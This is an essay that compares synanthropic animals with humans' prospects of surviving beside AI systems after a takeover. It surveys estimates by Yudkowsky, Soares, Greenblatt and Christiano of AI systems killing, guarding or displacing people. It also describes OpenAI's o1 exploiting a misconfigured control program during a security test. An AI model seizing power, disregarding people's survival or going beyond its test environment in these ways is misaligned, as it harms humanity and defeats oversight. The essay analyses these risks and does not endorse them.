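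Well-studied animals are also more likely to count as urban. In *Population fluctuations and synanthropy explain transmission risk in rodent-borne zoonoses*, Ecke, Han and colleagues (2022) classed 155 of 436 rodent species (36%) as synanthropic, though only six live mainly or entirely around human dwellings. They treated a species as non-synanthropic if they found no evidence either way. They chose the 436 largely because the animals carry human diseases or had been studied often, so 36% is not the share of all rodent species that live near people.

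Synanthropic rodents have less stable populations than other rodents. The study measured instability in 269 species by how much a population's size varied over time. The average index was 0.52 for synanthropic rodents and 0.39 for the others. The odds of a species being synanthropic rose 3.18-fold with each unit increase in the logarithm of the index.

The link could run either way. Rodents may spread into buildings when their numbers peak, or the unstable food supply around people may make their numbers swing. Study effort could also explain part of the link. When a species had several records, the researchers used the one with the largest swings, so well-studied species would tend to score higher on instability. They would also be more likely to count as synanthropic. In the path model, which allowed for the number of studies, the link between instability and synanthropy was only 0.12,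 compared with 0.29 for the number of studies.

Finally, a single label can hide regional differences within a species, as it would for the tree sparrow. Gibb, Redding and colleagues (2025) give the multimammate rat as another example in *Towards a 'people and nature' paradigm for biodiversity and infectious disease*. It lives closest to homes in rural West Africa but is rare in towns there because invasive rodents outcompete it.

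### The cases side by side

The table compares specific populations where possible. Its growth figures come from particular populations and periods, so they are not the fastest rates these animals could reach.

| Animal | Resource | Dependence on people | Growth | Response to removal | Why people tolerate it | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House mouse, St Kilda | Food and shelter in houses | High | Fast | Unknown | Hard to keep out | Extinct within about eight years of the evacuation |
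| House sparrow, cities | Spilled grain, gaps in buildings | High | Fast | Not a target | Does little harm | Declined |
| White-backed vulture, South Asia | Dead livestock | High | 13% a year in Nepal | Accidental poisoning nearly wiped it out | Cleared carcasses | Growing in Nepal, roughly stable in India |
| Manatee, Florida | Warm waste water | High on the Atlantic coast, low near springs | About 4% a year | Not a target | Affection and legal protection | Increased, but its refuges are due to close |
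| Brown rat | Food waste | High in cold countries | Very fast | Rebounds in most cities, but not in Alberta | Removal costs too much | Abundant |
| German cockroach | Food and heated rooms | Complete | Very fast | Evolves resistance | Thorough treatment costs too much | Widespread |
| Feral pigeon, Basel | Handouts and scraps | High | Fast | Withstood 20 years of killing | Some residents feed it | Fell after a campaign against feeding |
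| Large-billed crow, Tokyo | Rubbish | Partial | Moderate | Fell after trapping and better rubbish storage | Limited tolerance | Fell by more than half |
| Red fox, Bristol | Wild food and handouts | Low | 29% a year after mange | Other foxes fill the gaps | Many residents like it | Nearly lost to disease, then partly recovered |
| Long-tailed macaque, Lopburi | Handouts | High | 12% a year at Ubud | People caught about half in a week | Religion and tourism | Mostly caged |
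| Chimpanzee, Bossou | Forest food and crops | Partial | Very slow | Not a target | Villagers regard it as sacred | Fell from about 20 to fewer than 10 |

### Four ways of being lost

An animal that lives off people can lose its supply, as the mice of St Kilda did. A by-product can kill it, as diclofenac killed the vultures. People can also remove it, as Alberta does with each new rat infestation, or stop tolerating it, as they did in Lopburi.

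In the control equation for rats, *N* = *K*(1 − *h*/*r*), losing the supply lowers *K*, while accidental poisoning and deliberate removal both raise *h*. The two kinds of killing differ in practice, however. People who want to eradicate rats look for the survivors, whereas farmers using diclofenac had no reason to finish off the last vultures. But a deliberate campaign can run out of money, while poisoning vultures cost the farmers nothing extra and could have continued indefinitely.

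When people stop tolerating a species, they cut off its food or begin removing animals. Tolerance may end because of another loss, as it did in Lopburi after the tourists left. Animals that could survive a shortage might die because of how people respond to their behaviour during it.

Some losses don't fit any of these four. Disease caused most of the losses among Bristol's foxes and some of those among Bossou's chimpanzees, and competition from field mice probably contributed to the extinction on St Kilda.

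### Three ways of lasting

Fast breeding lets rat and pigeon populations recover from killing and brief shortages. It can't make up for a permanent loss of food and shelter, because if *K* is zero, the equation gives a population of zero however large *r* is. The St Kilda mouse could therefore die out even though mice breed quickly.

Going unnoticed helps an animal avoid removal. Cockroaches hide in walls, and many town foxes feed mainly at night. But being hidden doesn't protect an animal from accidental harm, since people are unlikely to check whether a new chemical is safe for an animal they have forgotten about.

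Protection works better against accidents and the loss of a supply. Governments banned the drug that killed vultures, and Florida's regulators require power companies to plan for manatees. But an animal can't easily be both protected and unnoticed, because people can only protect animals they know about.

Slow breeders need protection most. Four of the animals in the table have populations that grow by less than 15% a year: the vulture, the manatee, the macaque and the chimpanzee. None of them is secure without human help, and that help has not always been enough. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because slow-growing populations take longer to replace their losses. Humans also breed slowly, so they would belong in this group.

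### Where the cases disagree

It isn't clear that being useful to the host helps much. Vultures were useful and nearly died out, while Basel's pigeons do little for the city and still have thousands of supporters. Usefulness may protect an animal only if people understand the benefit and know what threatens it.

The evidence on intelligence is also mixed. Intelligence helped Seattle's crows recognise a trapper's mask and warn each other. Carnivores that visit cities have larger brains, which fits the idea that flexible behaviour helps an animal move between town and countryside. But cockroaches thrive with very small brains, the intelligent lion-tailed macaque does not prosper near settlements, and no great ape except humans has become common in cities.

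Intelligence can also draw people's attention to a species. Lopburi's macaques found ways to get food that made them much harder to ignore than hungry pigeons would have been, though their size and numbers also affected how people responded.

The trait studies can't settle whether people tolerate cleverer species less, because their databases describe the animals and not how people react to them. A better test would compare species that do similar amounts of damage and check whether people complain more often about the cleverer ones or try harder to remove them.

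## What writers on AI say about humans being left alive

AI systems that held decisive power could leave people alive in two ways. They might overlook people, having no preference about them and not finding it worthwhile to clear them out. Or they might spare people on purpose, because they cared about them a little or because someone else rewarded them for it. City rats survive in roughly the first way, while Florida's manatees survive partly in the second. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives an example of sparing, in which a superintelligence decides to keep humanity and sets aside resources for it.

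Synanthropic humans would depend on AI systems overlooking them. Many arguments that people would survive a takeover are arguments that AI systems would choose to spare them, so they support the synanthrope idea less than they seem to. Whether AI systems would be kind to people or trade with them is a separate dispute.

AI systems might also keep people alive because people are useful. Stock (2026) argues in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* that a superintelligence would have no need to get rid of such useful creatures. People would then be like working horses, safe only while there was work for them. Soares (2023) points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horse numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses are there because some people like them.

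One commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI system shaped by human culture might respect the boundaries of any being that already existed, and so avoid harming people without caring about humans in particular. This case is harder to classify, but it still counts as sparing people, because the system would have to notice them and adjust its plans.

### Room beside a dominant competitor

The commentator Schnurer claims that niches remain even beside a dominant competitor. This is true of many animals, including the rats and pigeons that live in cities. But a niche lasts only while the dominant party can't profitably use what is in it. People leave crumbs on the pavement, for example, because they aren't worth the effort of picking up.

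Soares applies the same test to living things. A wholly indifferent AI system would harvest them for energy if they contained more than it took to extract. More generally, it would take any resource that was worth more to it than the effort of taking it. Better technology would reduce that effort, so niches would tend to disappear. Schnurer's claim could therefore be correct in general, and humans could still be left with nothing, because they need land and energy that an AI industry could also use.

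Someone on an online forum suggested that AI systems would treat people as people treat wildlife. The two would live mostly separately, but the AI systems would pollute human habitat and occasionally demolish a city to make room for their infrastructure. Many animals live this way, but usually beside a host whose buildings spread fairly slowly. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that a misaligned superintelligence could expand its industry exponentially and much faster than human economies grow.

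How long the clearing would stay occasional depends on how fast AI infrastructure grew. Suppose it covered 0.1% of the world's land and doubled in area every year. It would cover about 3% of the land after five years and all of it after ten. If it doubled every ten years instead, covering all the land would take a century. People could keep living like wildlife in the long run only if the growth stopped or moved away from Earth.

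### Whether AI systems would go elsewhere

Some forum users expect AI systems to prefer the asteroid belt to Earth, because Earth's weather, mud and moisture are bad for machinery and its gravity makes it hard to move materials off the surface. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, likewise asks why a superintelligence that had trouble with Earth would stay, when the Solar System is full of other matter and energy.

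The problem with this argument is that people would have to survive until the AI systems left Earth. The systems would begin here, and they would probably have to build their first factories and rockets here too.

Soares adds that an AI system could use the Earth as well as the asteroids. One of his examples, burning living matter for energy, is weaker than it looks. He says from memory that burning the living matter on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it. If so, burning all of it would provide about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and an AI system could do this only once. That energy would matter to a system in a desperate hurry, but a more patient one would have a stronger reason to cover the ground with solar panels, which would be no better for the people living there.

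Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, takes on the idea that the Solar System is large enough for everyone. He considers a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of collectors that captures all the Sun's energy. If Earth has radius *R* and lies at distance *d* from the Sun, it intercepts this share of the sunlight:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

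Earth's radius *R* is 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun *d* is 150 billion metres, so Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave a hole for that light to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford the $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to hand it over.

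The comparison works for a wholly indifferent system. If the shell is worth building, the part facing Earth should collect about as much energy as any other part of the same size, so the system would have no reason to leave it out. The fact that a gap would lose little energy is relevant only if the system has some preference for keeping Earth alive, in which case it would be sparing people. Yudkowsky says such a system wouldn't even need a large Solar System, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

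His assumption that at least one AI system would try to capture all the sunlight is less secure. He argues that companies would treat an unambitious AI as a failure and build another, and that training AI systems on hard problems makes them persistent. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a computer and find a secret text, but the target failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control program, started a new copy of the target and had it print the text. Such persistence at an assigned task is far from evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy. But if there were many AI systems, only one would need to want that, provided the others didn't stop it.

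Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that rapid industrialisation would be more likely than a Dyson sphere to ruin Earth's climate, and that it was a much more important concern.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

People live in many remote and harsh places, and some would probably survive even a nuclear war. An AI system might not bother to pursue scattered groups that posed no threat. AISafety.info quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, who said the difficulty of killing nearly everyone was perhaps the most common argument made there against extinction from AI. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

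Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They said they could not rule extinction out, but thought anyone trying to cause it would face major constraints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). The newspaper says all three methods would need human action. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also trained in biology, compares automating the engineering of viruses to building with Lego without instructions, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.

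These are good reasons to doubt that an AI system could easily exterminate people now or in the near future. They are weaker after a takeover, when AI systems would already control most of the machinery needed for such an attack.

South Asia's vultures nearly disappeared although hardly anyone was trying to kill them. According to AISafety.info, the greatest danger to surviving humans would probably come from side effects of this kind. Factories and data centres might heat the planet's surface beyond what people could bear, or AI systems might cool it to compute more efficiently. Remote communities could escape a bomb or an epidemic, but not a change that affected the whole Earth.

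In any case, people who survived because they lived far from AI systems would not be synanthropes. They would be closer to urban avoiders.

### People as a possible source of rivals

Soares's other main argument is that humans who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. This has no close parallel among animals, since rats can damage a city but can't build a competitor to the people who run it. Soares thinks it would be easier for an AI system to kill people than to watch all of them closely enough to stop them from building a rival, especially while they were trying to evade the monitoring.

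Another participant in the discussion disputes how many resources guarding humans would take, arguing that several superintelligent AI guards per human would use few resources compared with what the human needs to stay alive. The guards could also run the human's habitat. Christiano also thinks an advanced AI civilisation could make itself almost completely safe from people using less than a trillionth of its resources.

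If they are right, a secure AI system would not need to kill people for its own safety. But guarding them would take some effort, so the system would need a reason to let them live. People under permanent guard would also be living in something like a zoo. The reply answers Soares's claim that people would have to die, but concedes that AI systems would have good reason to pay attention to them.

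This makes it harder for people to rely on being overlooked. An AI system could safely ignore people only if it knew they couldn't build a rival, and it would have to check on them to know that. It might instead destroy chip factories and large computers, then leave scattered farmers alone. People living off an AI system's by-products would be harder to ignore than farmers, because they would live near its machines and might be able to steal parts.

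The danger would probably be greatest early on, when AI systems were weakest. Christiano says a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or might kill them because that was the only sure way to stop them fighting back. Even AI systems that eventually lost interest in people might first treat them as enemies.

### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

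In 2025 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a general audience. They argue that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In the fifth chapter they discuss, among other questions, why AI systems wouldn't leave people alone in such a big universe.

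The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, gives two main answers to the hope that AI would leave humans alive. It argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI system is unlikely to care about them even a little.

The efficiency argument is a good reply to Stock. If an AI system kept people for their work, it would replace them once it could build something better. But the argument doesn't rule out people surviving because the AI overlooks them. Rats aren't an efficient solution to any of a city's problems, yet cities are full of them because people don't put every street to its best use. The argument needs a further premise, that a superintelligence would leave very little unused. Yudkowsky tries to supply it with his claims about persistence and unlimited appetite, which are less certain than the claim about efficiency.

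In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a slight concern for people could take many forms, most of them bad. An AI system might alter people to suit its tastes, much as a conservationist might remove the cruellest parasites from nature. It might copy their minds into a simulation and leave them there, or grant any wish so carelessly that someone soon wished everyone dead. These examples are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show that an AI system could intend to keep people and still give them a life they wouldn't want. A rat that people ignore, by comparison, lives as it likes.

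A reviewer in Lawfare thinks the book leaves its main thesis unproven because it does not settle three questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Soares has not changed his mind, and in September 2026 Vesti quoted him as saying that the most likely outcome was the death of every person on the planet.

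### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die, on average, and there would be a 25% chance of human extinction. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts changing people beyond recognition without their consent as killing them.

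| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| AI systems wanting to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% | Not given |
| The takeover itself | Not given | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | Not given | 25% | 50% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. The three extinction risks add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26% and brings the average share of people killed to about half.

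His estimate for industrial expansion depends on how much AI systems would have to give up to keep people alive. He thinks doing so would probably delay their growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they might eventually reach in space, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough for them to do it.

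Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems would have at least a slight wish to keep people alive at about 85%. He gives a 20% chance that this wouldn't be enough, but lowers it to 15% because some AI systems might care much more. Multiplying 85% by 85% gives a 72% chance that people are safe from the expansion. He raises this slightly because AI systems might not want to expand quickly, which leaves roughly the 25% risk in the table.

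An AI system with a slight wish to keep humans alive might still not do so. It might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or unable to accept one because it is racing other AI systems. It might also never get round to something it cared about so little. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. He thinks AI systems might do better, but people's slow response to the vultures' decline is a reason to doubt this.

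Greenblatt's estimate gives almost no support to the hope that AI systems would overlook people. He says that everyone would die if AI systems had no wish to keep people alive and nobody else gave them a reason to. The closest case to being overlooked is one where AI systems don't expand quickly, but this possibility changes his result by only a few percentage points, because their other activities might kill people too. He and Soares disagree about how likely AI systems are to spare people, but they largely agree that indifferent AI systems would kill everyone.

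The estimates depend heavily on that disagreement. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes puts the chance that AI systems would care even a little about humans at no more than 10–15%. Using that figure in Greenblatt's calculation instead of his 85% raises the chance of mass death from industrial expansion to around 90%. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the figures are more useful for showing where people disagree than for predicting how many would die.

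### Why the odds differ

In his reply to Soares, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%. He estimated that AI systems would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing people. With so little to gain, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources in deciding whether to spare people. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on all sorts of causes.

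He thought war between AI systems was the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days matters little to a society that will last for billions of years, but it could decide a war, so AI systems that would otherwise spare people might strip their land to avoid losing. People living off such a system would be in danger even if it wasn't hostile to them. He thought a wholly indifferent AI system could also kill people incidentally while taking resources, but he considered this less likely.

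Part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. Soares answered that AI systems might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but that he would count replacing people with an improved copy as killing them. He also didn't rule out a small future for humanity on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. Another participant said a zoo is much the same as being left alone while the AI systems take the rest of the universe. The two may be similar in the resources they use, but humans in a zoo would need a keeper to look after them.

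Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, and as saying that "most people could die" as a result. These remarks are compatible with his earlier estimate but don't include a probability.

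The article also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Greenblatt's 25% assumes that a takeover has already happened, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If both figures were right and takeover were the only route to extinction, the chance of a takeover in that decade would have to exceed 40%. It could be lower if Hubinger's figure includes other routes, such as people using AI to make biological weapons.

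## Whether a world built by AI would feed and shelter people

If AI systems took over and neither killed people nor looked after them, people would still need food. Most synanthropes eat what their hosts eat or grow, such as grain, bread and kitchen scraps, but AI systems don't eat. Their machines turn electricity into heat and eventually wear out, so an AI industry would mostly leave behind warmth, scrap metal and disused buildings.

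### Power for 550 million bodies

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is an average of about 55 gigawatts. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2,000 kilocalories a day, according to the science magazine Nautilus. Dividing one by the other gives

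55,000,000,000 W / 100 W = 550,000,000

Data centres use about as much power as the bodies of 550 million people. The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about as much energy as the bodies of 1.1 billion people use in a year.

Nearly all of this energy leaves the building as heat, which can warm people but can't feed them. Power stations kept Florida's manatees warm, but many still starved when the seagrass died.

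Data centres give off a lot of heat, which would be useful to people in cold countries. The IEA says a single rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, has to get rid of as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a model of a Swiss university campus in which data centres supplied up to 40% of the district heating. But the heat has to be produced near the people who need it, at a useful temperature, and someone has to agree to pipe it to them, which an AI system with no interest in people would have no reason to do.

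Heat can also help people grow food. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) cites research on using data centres to heat greenhouses in sub-Arctic regions. The plants would still need light, water and nutrients from other sources.

People could grow crops under electric lamps instead, but this takes a huge amount of power. If, for illustration, 1% of the electricity ended up as energy in food, each person would need 10 kilowatts, and the whole 55 gigawatts would feed about 5.5 million people instead of 550 million. A village of 100 would need a megawatt. That power would not be a by-product, and an AI system would be much more likely to notice its loss than people in a city are to notice animals eating their scraps.

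The waste heat might also be reused. *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (2026) proposes using it to capture carbon dioxide from the air. The plan assumes that operators could recycle 46% of the waste heat from ordinary servers and 89% from the most powerful AI servers it considers. Other researchers have proposed using the heat for desalination, refrigeration or generating electricity. People hope to benefit from these projects now, but an AI industry could reuse its heat for its own purposes and leave less for anyone nearby.

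### Animals at solar farms and power lines

Solar farms, power lines and substations are the closest things we have to a landscape built for machines. Few people work at them, and hardly anyone eats there. The animals that use them seem to gain places to perch, nest and hunt, but the land around the equipment still provides most of their food.

The clearest example is a 214-hectare solar farm in New Mexico's desert grasslands. Young, Meliopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of Solar Energy Development On Breeding Birds in Desert Grasslands*, compared 20 plots inside it with 80 plots up to 1,600 metres away. They counted birds at each plot four times a year in 2014 and 2015, and trapped insects and spiders on the ground.

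Distance from the solar farm made no significant difference for insect-eating songbirds, but they were more likely to use plots with more grasshoppers and crickets. The operators mowed the native grass under the panels instead of scraping the ground bare, and they sprayed no pesticides during the study. Young and colleagues note that a site scraped bare would be unlikely to support ground-nesting songbirds. An AI system might well choose bare ground because it needs no mowing and can't catch fire.

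Two synanthropic birds, the Eurasian collared dove and the house finch, lived almost entirely inside the solar farm, and both increased between the two years. This shows that a site with very few people can attract synanthropes, but not that panels can feed them, because neither bird depends mainly on insects and the researchers didn't measure what else they ate there. The study covers only one site and has no counts from before it was built.

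Solar panels can share land with crops. In *Habitat Use of Birds on a High‐Mounted Agrivoltaic Trial Plot*, cameras recorded 21 bird species on farmland under raised panels and 17 on a similar plot without panels. The plot with panels also had 60% of the 1,291 detections, although yellow wagtails and wood pigeons clearly preferred the open one. With only one plot of each kind, something other than the panels could explain the difference. For people, the bird counts are less relevant than the farming, which continued under the panels because the designers wanted both food and electricity.

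Power lines mostly give birds somewhere to perch. *Do Power Lines and Protected Areas Present a Catch-22 Situation* tracked nine Cape vultures in southern Africa. Land within 50 metres of a transmission line made up about 0.5% of their range, but about 21% of the places where they were stationary. *Power lines, roads, and avian nest survival* found higher densities of crows, cowbirds and birds of prey along power lines than along unpaved roads. *Positive and negative impacts of electrical infrastructure on animal biodiversity* (Bennett, Watson and Watson, 2025) gives the nesting success of white storks and the hunting success of saker falcons as examples of benefits, but also describes many birds dying from collisions or electrocution.

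An animal that gets electrocuted can cause problems for its host too. *Snake Electrocution on Power Distribution Infrastructure in South Korea* explains that an animal touching two parts at different voltages can cause a short circuit, which may kill it and cut off the electricity. Utilities therefore have a reason to keep animals away even if they don't care whether the animals live. People looking for shelter or power in an AI system's buildings could cause similar faults.

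Neglect can leave room for living things. *Risk-Based Assessment of 132 kV Electric Distribution Substations and Proximal Residential Areas* reports that 28 of 30 substations in one South African district scored below 75% for housekeeping, partly because of weeds. Substations should have no vegetation, but nobody was there to supervise the upkeep. Robots could do this work without lapses in attention or time off, so an AI industry might leave fewer weeds.

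This evidence is limited for judging whether a world built by AI would feed and shelter people. About 77% of the 815 publications that Bennett and colleagues reviewed covered birds, which can feed over a wide area and return to a pylon. Research on solar farms is even more limited on some points. *Existing evidence on the effects of photovoltaic panels on biodiversity* found more than 400 observations, but only 12 were on animal deaths, 3 on bird behaviour and none on bat behaviour.

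### Land to fall back on

If the by-products ran out, people could try to farm for themselves. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or roughly 0.2 hectares per person. Without machinery and factory-made fertiliser, that land would feed fewer people, but still a good many, as long as they could use it and had enough water and a tolerable climate.

Data centres don't currently threaten that land on a global scale. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) lists a 300-megawatt solar farm in Texas that covers about 931 hectares and a planned 500-megawatt farm in Nevada that would cover about 1,416, or around 3 hectares per megawatt for each. *Human-Caused High Direct Mortality in Birds* gives a lower rule of thumb of about 1.6–2.4 hectares per megawatt. At 3 hectares per megawatt, and if panels produce a quarter of their capacity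 on average, running every data centre on solar power would take about 220 gigawatts of panels covering 660,000 hectares, an area equal to about 0.04% of the world's cropland.

The amount would have to double a little over eleven times to equal all the cropland. At the rate the IEA projects through 2030, with consumption doubling about every five years, this would take around 56 years. The actual outcome could differ, because the industry could grow faster and much of the growth could go into deserts, other energy sources or space.

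Farmland would also be worth much more to a machine economy as a site for solar panels than as a source of food. The 0.2 hectares that feed one person could hold about 65 kilowatts of panels, which would produce an average of 16 kilowatts, or 160 times the power that the person's body uses. Panels would probably fill deserts first because deserts are sunny and few people farm them, but some American solar projects are already planned for farmland. An industry whose demand for electricity kept growing would eventually have a strong reason to take the fields too.

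### When an economy stops needing people

People could lose access to land and food even if no AI system ever seized control. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that gradual progress in AI could permanently disempower humanity. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this would happen. AI systems replace human workers and then the people who make economic decisions. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, and governments rely on AI systems in place of democratic participation. Each change makes the others harder to reverse, so institutions slowly stop serving people.

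The economic part matters most for food. Employers now need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have practical reasons to keep people fed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains how employers could lose their reason. If developers can add AI workers faster than anyone can build factories and infrastructure, capable labour becomes abundant while physical resources stay scarce. Wages could then fall below the cost of living.

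The usual and correct reply is that people would still have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI systems were better at every job, they could gain by leaving some work to people and concentrating on what they did best. But this doesn't guarantee a wage that buys food. At an illustrative price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, solar panels on the 0.2 hectares that grow one person's food would produce about $7,000 of electricity a year, before the cost of building them. If that land were scarce, people would have to pay enough for its food to outbid anyone who wanted the land for electricity. Someone whose work was worth less than this might be unable to afford food.

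*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough, objects that people could still have income without earning wages. They would still own companies and other assets, and AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems didn't earn wages, all income would go to the human owners. If they did, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

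The notes conclude that wealth and power would probably end up with a small number of people, not that everyone would lose them. The author guesses that if AI systems did what people intended, all humans losing power would be about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Change would also come slowly enough for people to see problems and respond.

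This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, and Kulveit and colleagues need a better explanation of why owners would give up assets they could keep. But it is much less reassuring for people who own nothing. It also relies on property rights, which only work if a government enforces them. Someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them has no wage to fall back on, as a worker who loses their savings would.

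Competition for land might create an incentive to stop producing food, which would harm people. That incentive would be weak today because solar farms need so little land, and it would stay weak for as long as governments protect farmland. It could become strong in a much larger economy where few people had any money to spend on food.

### How little removal it would take

The control equation *N* = *K*(1 − *h*/*r*), which explains why rats survive poisoning, gives a much worse result for humans because their yearly growth rate *r* is at most about 0.03, compared with the 3 used for rats. The table shows the results at the same removal rates. The halving times apply once a population is too small for food and space to limit it.

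| Removal rate *h* | Share removed in a year, ignoring births | Rats (*r* = 3) | Humans (*r* = 0.03) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.015 | 1.5% | Settle at 99.5% of *K* | Settle at 50% of *K* |
| 0.04 | 4% | Settle at 99% of *K* | Halve every 69 years |
| 1 | 63% | Settle at 67% of *K* | Halve every 9 months |
| 4 | 98% | Halve every 8 months | Halve every 2 months |

Rates that would barely affect a rat population would halve the human population or slowly eliminate it. With *h* at 1, eight billion people would fall to 5,000 in about 15 years. With *h* at 0.04, the same decline would take about 1,400 years, leaving a lot of time to find and address the cause.

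Pollution that killed 4% of people a year would have the same effect as a campaign to kill that many, but it would be very obvious, because less than 1% of the world's people currently die each year.

Humans are easy to find as well. A rat can live in a wall, but a farming village of 100 people would need about 20 hectares of fields at today's average, which satellites can easily see. The IEA already uses satellites to track the construction of AI data centres and to check which gas-fired power projects have started clearing land. An AI system could look for crops in the same way if it had a reason to.

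### Culture, tools and bargaining

People differ from rats in more than size and breeding rate, the only differences considered so far. They can raise the carrying capacity of a place by farming it, irrigating it and storing food for the winter. They can also use things they can't eat, for example by making scrap metal into ploughs or using waste heat to lengthen the growing season. The mice of St Kilda could do none of this and had to live on whatever remained when the islanders left.

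People can also prepare for a loss before it happens. Manatees can't know that a power station will close in ten years, but people who expected to lose an AI system's heat could insulate their houses, save seed or move south. People can also investigate what is harming them. South Asia's vultures couldn't discover that a cattle drug was killing them, so humans had to. A human community with an unknown poison in its water could test the water and try another well.

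These abilities depend on knowledge that people can lose. Nautilus puts average energy use in the most developed countries at around 10,000 watts per person, a hundred times what the body needs. Much of that energy runs the machines that grow, move and cook food. Few people in those countries could feed themselves by farming now, and fewer might be able to after two or three generations of relying on AI systems. Manatee calves learn from their mothers to spend the winter at power stations, and human children could similarly learn from their parents to depend on AI.

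People could bargain for food and shelter by offering work, local knowledge or a promise to leave the machines alone. This has no real parallel among animals, since a rat can't offer to stop chewing cables in return for grain.

To get much from an agreement with AI systems, people would need to offer something the systems wanted and couldn't easily take or make. Human work would lose value as machines improved. A promise not to cause damage would be worth something only if people could cause it, and then the AI systems might think it safer to remove them. The systems would also have to keep their side of the agreement after people had become too weak to enforce it.

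People would therefore have the most bargaining power early on, while AI systems still needed them to run power stations, factories and mines. Jedlička criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for leaving out this period of possible resistance. Both describe changes that make further losses of control more likely, but hardly any that make them less likely. He finds it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

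The IEA reports that communities are already pushing back against data centre projects. This resistance is a reason to doubt any prediction that simply extends current trends, though it doesn't mean people would win. Jedlička himself expects major social conflict, and thinks fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives.

All of this helps people most before a takeover, or afterwards if AI systems are still weak or divided. It would help much less against a single system that was better at planning and negotiating than any human. People have an advantage over mice because they are cleverer, but how much that helps them here depends on how clever they are compared with their AI host.

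### With human customers and without them

How useful the animal evidence is depends mainly on whether the AI industry still serves people.

Suppose first that a world built by AI does feed and shelter people. Machines do nearly all the work, but people own the companies or receive tax-funded incomes, and they spend their money on food, housing and entertainment. AI systems keep running farms and delivering groceries because someone pays for them. Most people in this world are customers rather than synanthropes, and their security depends on property law and politics, where comparisons with animals don't help.

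The people left without an income could live on what the customers threw away, as some people already do by searching through rubbish. The evidence from rats and pigeons applies fairly directly to their food supply, because the customers would still eat human food and waste some of it. The supply would shrink if the customers wasted less or the machines began locking up the bins. But the people without an income would have relatives, legal rights and perhaps votes, so the way cities treat pigeons is a poor guide to how others would treat them.

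Now suppose the industry has no human customers. AI systems build power stations, mines and computers to make more of the same. Nobody produces food, so there are no scraps. Stocks left in old warehouses and the last full grain stores would help until people used them up. A synanthropic human would have less to eat in this world than in the first, even though people would most need to live that way here.

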